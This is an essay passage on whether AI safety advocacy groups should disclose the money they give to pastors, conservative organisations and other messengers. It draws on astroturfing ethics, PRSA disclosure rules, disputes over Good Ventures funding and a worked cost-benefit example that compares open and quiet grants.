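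If safety groups stopped supporting speakers, the public would hear more from the industry's speakers. That is a good reason to pay for speakers, but the groups should disclose the payments. They are asking the public to trust them about an unfamiliar danger, and being caught doing what they accuse companies of could damage that trust. Safety groups also can't count on winning a spending contest. Leicht describes a 2026 Democratic primary in New York in which the two sides spent enormous sums for and against Alex Bores, a supporter of AI safety, and the candidate who had been the favourite from the start won.

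Finally, spontaneous allies may arrive too late. A denomination can take years to agree on a statement, and someone who thinks that people could lose control of AI within five years will not want to wait. This is a strong argument for anyone who accepts that timing. But people recruited in a hurry have the shortest record of concern and the least time to learn the subject, so they are the easiest to discredit. Urgency is therefore a reason to help pastors who already preach about AI before trying to recruit new ones.

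### Does hidden support wrong listeners if the message is true?

It isn't obvious that a safety group wrongs anyone by paying a pastor to warn people about AI if the warning is true, he believes it, and nobody ever discovers the payment.

Defenders of the CIA's student programme argued that American diplomats could not approach young activists who were fighting their own governments, so only secret money, given through groups that seemed independent, could reach them (The Daily Beast's *Was I a CIA Spy?*). The writer Louis Menand suggested that the money affected who was in a position to speak but did not lead anyone to say things they didn't believe.

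Practical Ethics' *What's wrong with paid comment?* (2015), an Oxford blog post, calls Menand's claim naive. People sensibly form beliefs by noticing how many others hold a view and how prominent those others are, because nobody can check everything alone. A sponsor who pays people to express one opinion, or promotes those who hold it, makes this method less reliable. A reader's comment under the post is more precise, objecting to the false appearance of independence but not to payment itself. Twenty-seven people praising something is good evidence if they speak independently, but much weaker evidence if they are really one voice. *Online astroturfing* (Chan, 2024) likewise argues that astroturfing does harm beyond spreading falsehoods, because it exploits people's tendency to follow the crowd.

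This seems right, and it explains why a true message is not a full defence. A churchgoer who hears the paid pastor may end up with a true belief, but the safety group has decided for her how much to trust him. If she had known about the grant, she might have asked him harder questions or looked for a second opinion. Wood made a similar complaint when he learned about the CIA. He called its involvement "a basic perversion of the democratic processes" of the student association. Even members who agreed with every policy had lost something by debating and voting without knowing who was paying.

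Secrecy about funding is easier to defend when it protects someone. An activist in a dictatorship could go to prison if her funder's name came out, whereas an American pastor usually risks only awkward questions. Messengers also don't need to disclose trivial ties, such as one free lunch at an AI conference, because no reasonable listener would trust them less for having them.

The public relations profession has a clear rule on payments. PRSA's *Disclosure by Expert Commentators and Professional Spokespersons of Payments or Financial Interests* (2005) says that disclosure must come before or with the message, in the same public forum, and that everyone in the chain of payment has a duty to disclose. A safety group that follows this rule can't leave disclosure to the pastor's conscience and should make it a condition of the grant.

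### Good Ventures and the shortage of conservative groups

Leicht's essay *The Flood* argues that too few organisations speak for AI safety in Washington and that they think too much alike. His example is a draft bill from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, which would have made the strictest state rules on advanced AI national in return for overriding many other state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that did not discuss the bill's merits for safety. Leicht, who acknowledges that he liked the draft, attributes the reaction to alliances that leave the movement acting like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat".

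He wants donors to support groups that can each speak to a different political audience, and to accept that these groups will fight one another. He argues that open disagreement looks much less like an influence campaign, but this is true only if the disagreement is real. Twelve groups with different names and one donor could look like twelve front groups, and a conservative group that exists because a donor in San Francisco wanted one is open to the same charge. The best evidence of independence would be a donor renewing a group's grant after it had campaigned against a bill the donor strongly supported.

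People in the movement disagree about whether a lack of funding helps explain the shortage. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, claimed that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) would not fund policy work even slightly right of centre because of Dustin Moskovitz's ties to the Democratic Party. Moskovitz and his wife pay for most of the foundation's grants through their philanthropy, Good Ventures. Luke Muehlhauser, whose team handled the foundation's grants on AI policy, said in late 2024 that Good Ventures had indicated it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI, but that the limits were fuzzy and much narrower than Habryka claimed. His team regularly recommended conservative projects to other donors, who had millions of dollars available. He said that the real shortage was of promising projects, and that years of searching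 had turned up only a few.

Habryka answered that founders who expect the largest donor to refuse them will avoid working with the right, so a search would not find them. Both men could be correct, because few people would apply if the funding situation had discouraged them early on. Habryka also estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, and Habryka conceded that he knew much less about the AI policy grants.

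In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, which its hosts describe as pretty one-sided, Habryka dates the change to between mid-2023 and early 2024, when, he says, Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation. Open Philanthropy had funded conservatives before then. Fox News' *Former progressive makes STUNNING admission on BLM* reports that it gave $612,000 to the American Conservative Union, which hosts the conservative conference CPAC and ran a centre for criminal justice reform. In October 2025 the foundation announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI projects, case by case.

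The arrangement Muehlhauser described creates a disclosure problem. If his team finds a conservative group and another donor funds it, the group can truthfully say that it has never taken Moskovitz's money. But a reporter who later learned that Muehlhauser's team had recommended the grant would still have a story. Under PRSA's rule about the chain of payment, the group would name the donor, and it would be wise to name the recommender too.

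### Geoffrey Miller at a conservative conference

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, calls himself a political conservative and an effective altruist. In September 2025 he spoke in Washington at the National Conservatism conference, which had about 1,200 registered attendees. He argued that superintelligent AI would ruin five things conservatives care about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He spent most of the talk on the last four, because he had found that many people are oddly unconcerned about extinction.

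Miller does well on the tests of independence. He had been warning about AI for roughly ten years, and he went to the conference on his own initiative to find allies. It is less clear whether he belongs to the group he was speaking for. He is an agnostic, but he told an audience he knew to be largely Christian to treat the developers of superintelligence as "apostates to our faith". He later published the text for effective altruists, but the talk itself does not mention effective altruism, although it criticises the "liberal Bay Area atheists" who build AI.

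When Miller later told viewers of Bannon's War Room that he had "a prayer" for AI developers, a commenter warned that many would take the word literally and might decide he was not genuine if they learned that he practised no religion. The commenter advised him to say openly that he was not a Christian and to aim to be an outsider who understands conservatives. Miller replied that an agnostic may pray when facing extinction, and that his followers already knew him as an insider on the right.

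Miller's reply may be sincere, but the commenter's advice is better. Saying "I'm not a believer, but I think you are right to fear this" would do him little harm with a religious audience, and a critic could not later expose his lack of belief. He could be equally open about his links to effective altruism.

His outreach also shows why a messenger's knowledge matters. Miller told the conference that people generally become more pessimistic about AI as they learn more about it. A reader of the published text asked for evidence, pointing out that thousands of AI company employees know a great deal about AI and still build it. Miller then narrowed the claim to people who know about AI risk and AI safety. The effective altruists saw this correction, but the conservatives in the hall had heard only the original claim.

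### Which kinds of support are best?

**Open grants without control over content** pay for work that would otherwise not happen. The funder still chooses whom to amplify, as with the Future of Life Institute's religious grants, and recipients waiting for the next payment may censor themselves. Paying the whole sum upfront would remove much of that pressure.

**Unpaid briefings** are cheap and don't make messengers dependent on the group. The group still chooses the evidence, but it could compensate by inviting a critic to speak and, as CNA did, publishing the list of briefers.

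**Money from the messenger's own community** gives a safety group no influence, and it shows that some members care enough to pay. But it is slow to raise and favours rich churches. The members also gain influence instead, because a pastor who depends on their donations may avoid telling them things they don't want to hear. A safety group could offer to match whatever a congregation raises, so that its funding depends on the members' interest.

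**Supporting groups that already hold the view** does the least to change what people say. Leicht prefers this approach and praises Encode, which combined its work as a youth organisation with legislation against sexual images of children. Donors have to accept the group's priorities. A union that worries about jobs will keep talking about jobs, and outsiders will notice if it starts talking about extinction a month after the grant.

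Most safety groups should start by supporting existing organisations and offering briefings. Open grants make sense when a speaker has a record of concern and a specific project, but can't fund it locally.

### A worked decision

Take the pastor who preached about lonely teenagers and chatbots before any safety group contacted him. He would like to run workshops for 400 other ministers, which would cost $40,000. A safety group can fund him openly, fund him quietly or only brief him. The following estimates are invented, and the unit is one minister who comes to take the risks of AI seriously:

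- With a quiet grant, he persuades 20% of the 400, or 80 ministers.
- With an open grant, some ministers discount what he says, and he persuades 15%, or 60.
- With only a briefing, he talks to 80 ministers he already meets and persuades 20%, or 16.
- The quiet grant has a 30% chance of coming out, which would cost 120 ministers, including some who would otherwise have listened to other pastors. The expected loss is 36.
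- Critics have a 30% chance of attacking the open grant successfully, which would cost 20 ministers. The expected loss is 6.
- Spent elsewhere, the $40,000 would persuade 30 ministers.

| Choice | Ministers persuaded | Expected loss | Value of the money elsewhere | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grant | 60 | 6 | 30 | 24 |
| Quiet grant | 80 | 36 | 30 | 14 |
| Briefing only | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

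The open grant wins, but not by much. Changing any one of these estimates would change the choice:

| Estimate | Starting value | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the quiet grant comes out | 30% | Below about 22%, the quiet grant does best |
| Ministers lost if it does | 120 | Below about 87, the quiet grant does best |
| Share persuaded after he announces the grant | 15% | Below 13%, the briefing does best |
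| Ministers the money would persuade elsewhere | 30 | Above 38, the briefing does best |
| Chance that his denomination would pay if the group did not | 0% | Above 12.5%, the briefing does best |

The last row assumes that workshops paid for by the denomination would persuade 80 ministers, since nobody would have a reason to discount them.

On these figures, a group confident of keeping its secret would choose the quiet grant, which scores 38 at a 10% chance of exposure, compared with 24 for the open grant. This is why the moral argument matters. The quiet grant persuades 20 more ministers than the open one only because they don't know who is paying. If the group refuses to count those 20, the quiet grant's score falls from 14 to −6, and it beats the open grant only if the chance of exposure is below 5%. Even then, the group would be deceiving the other 60 ministers.

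The denomination's willingness to pay is the easiest estimate to check, so the group should brief the pastor and encourage him to ask. If the denomination refuses, the group could pay for one workshop of 50 ministers, have the pastor announce the grant at the start, and survey the ministers before and after. With so few people, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 13% from 15%. But the survey would probably show whether the announcement had made the ministers stop listening altogether.
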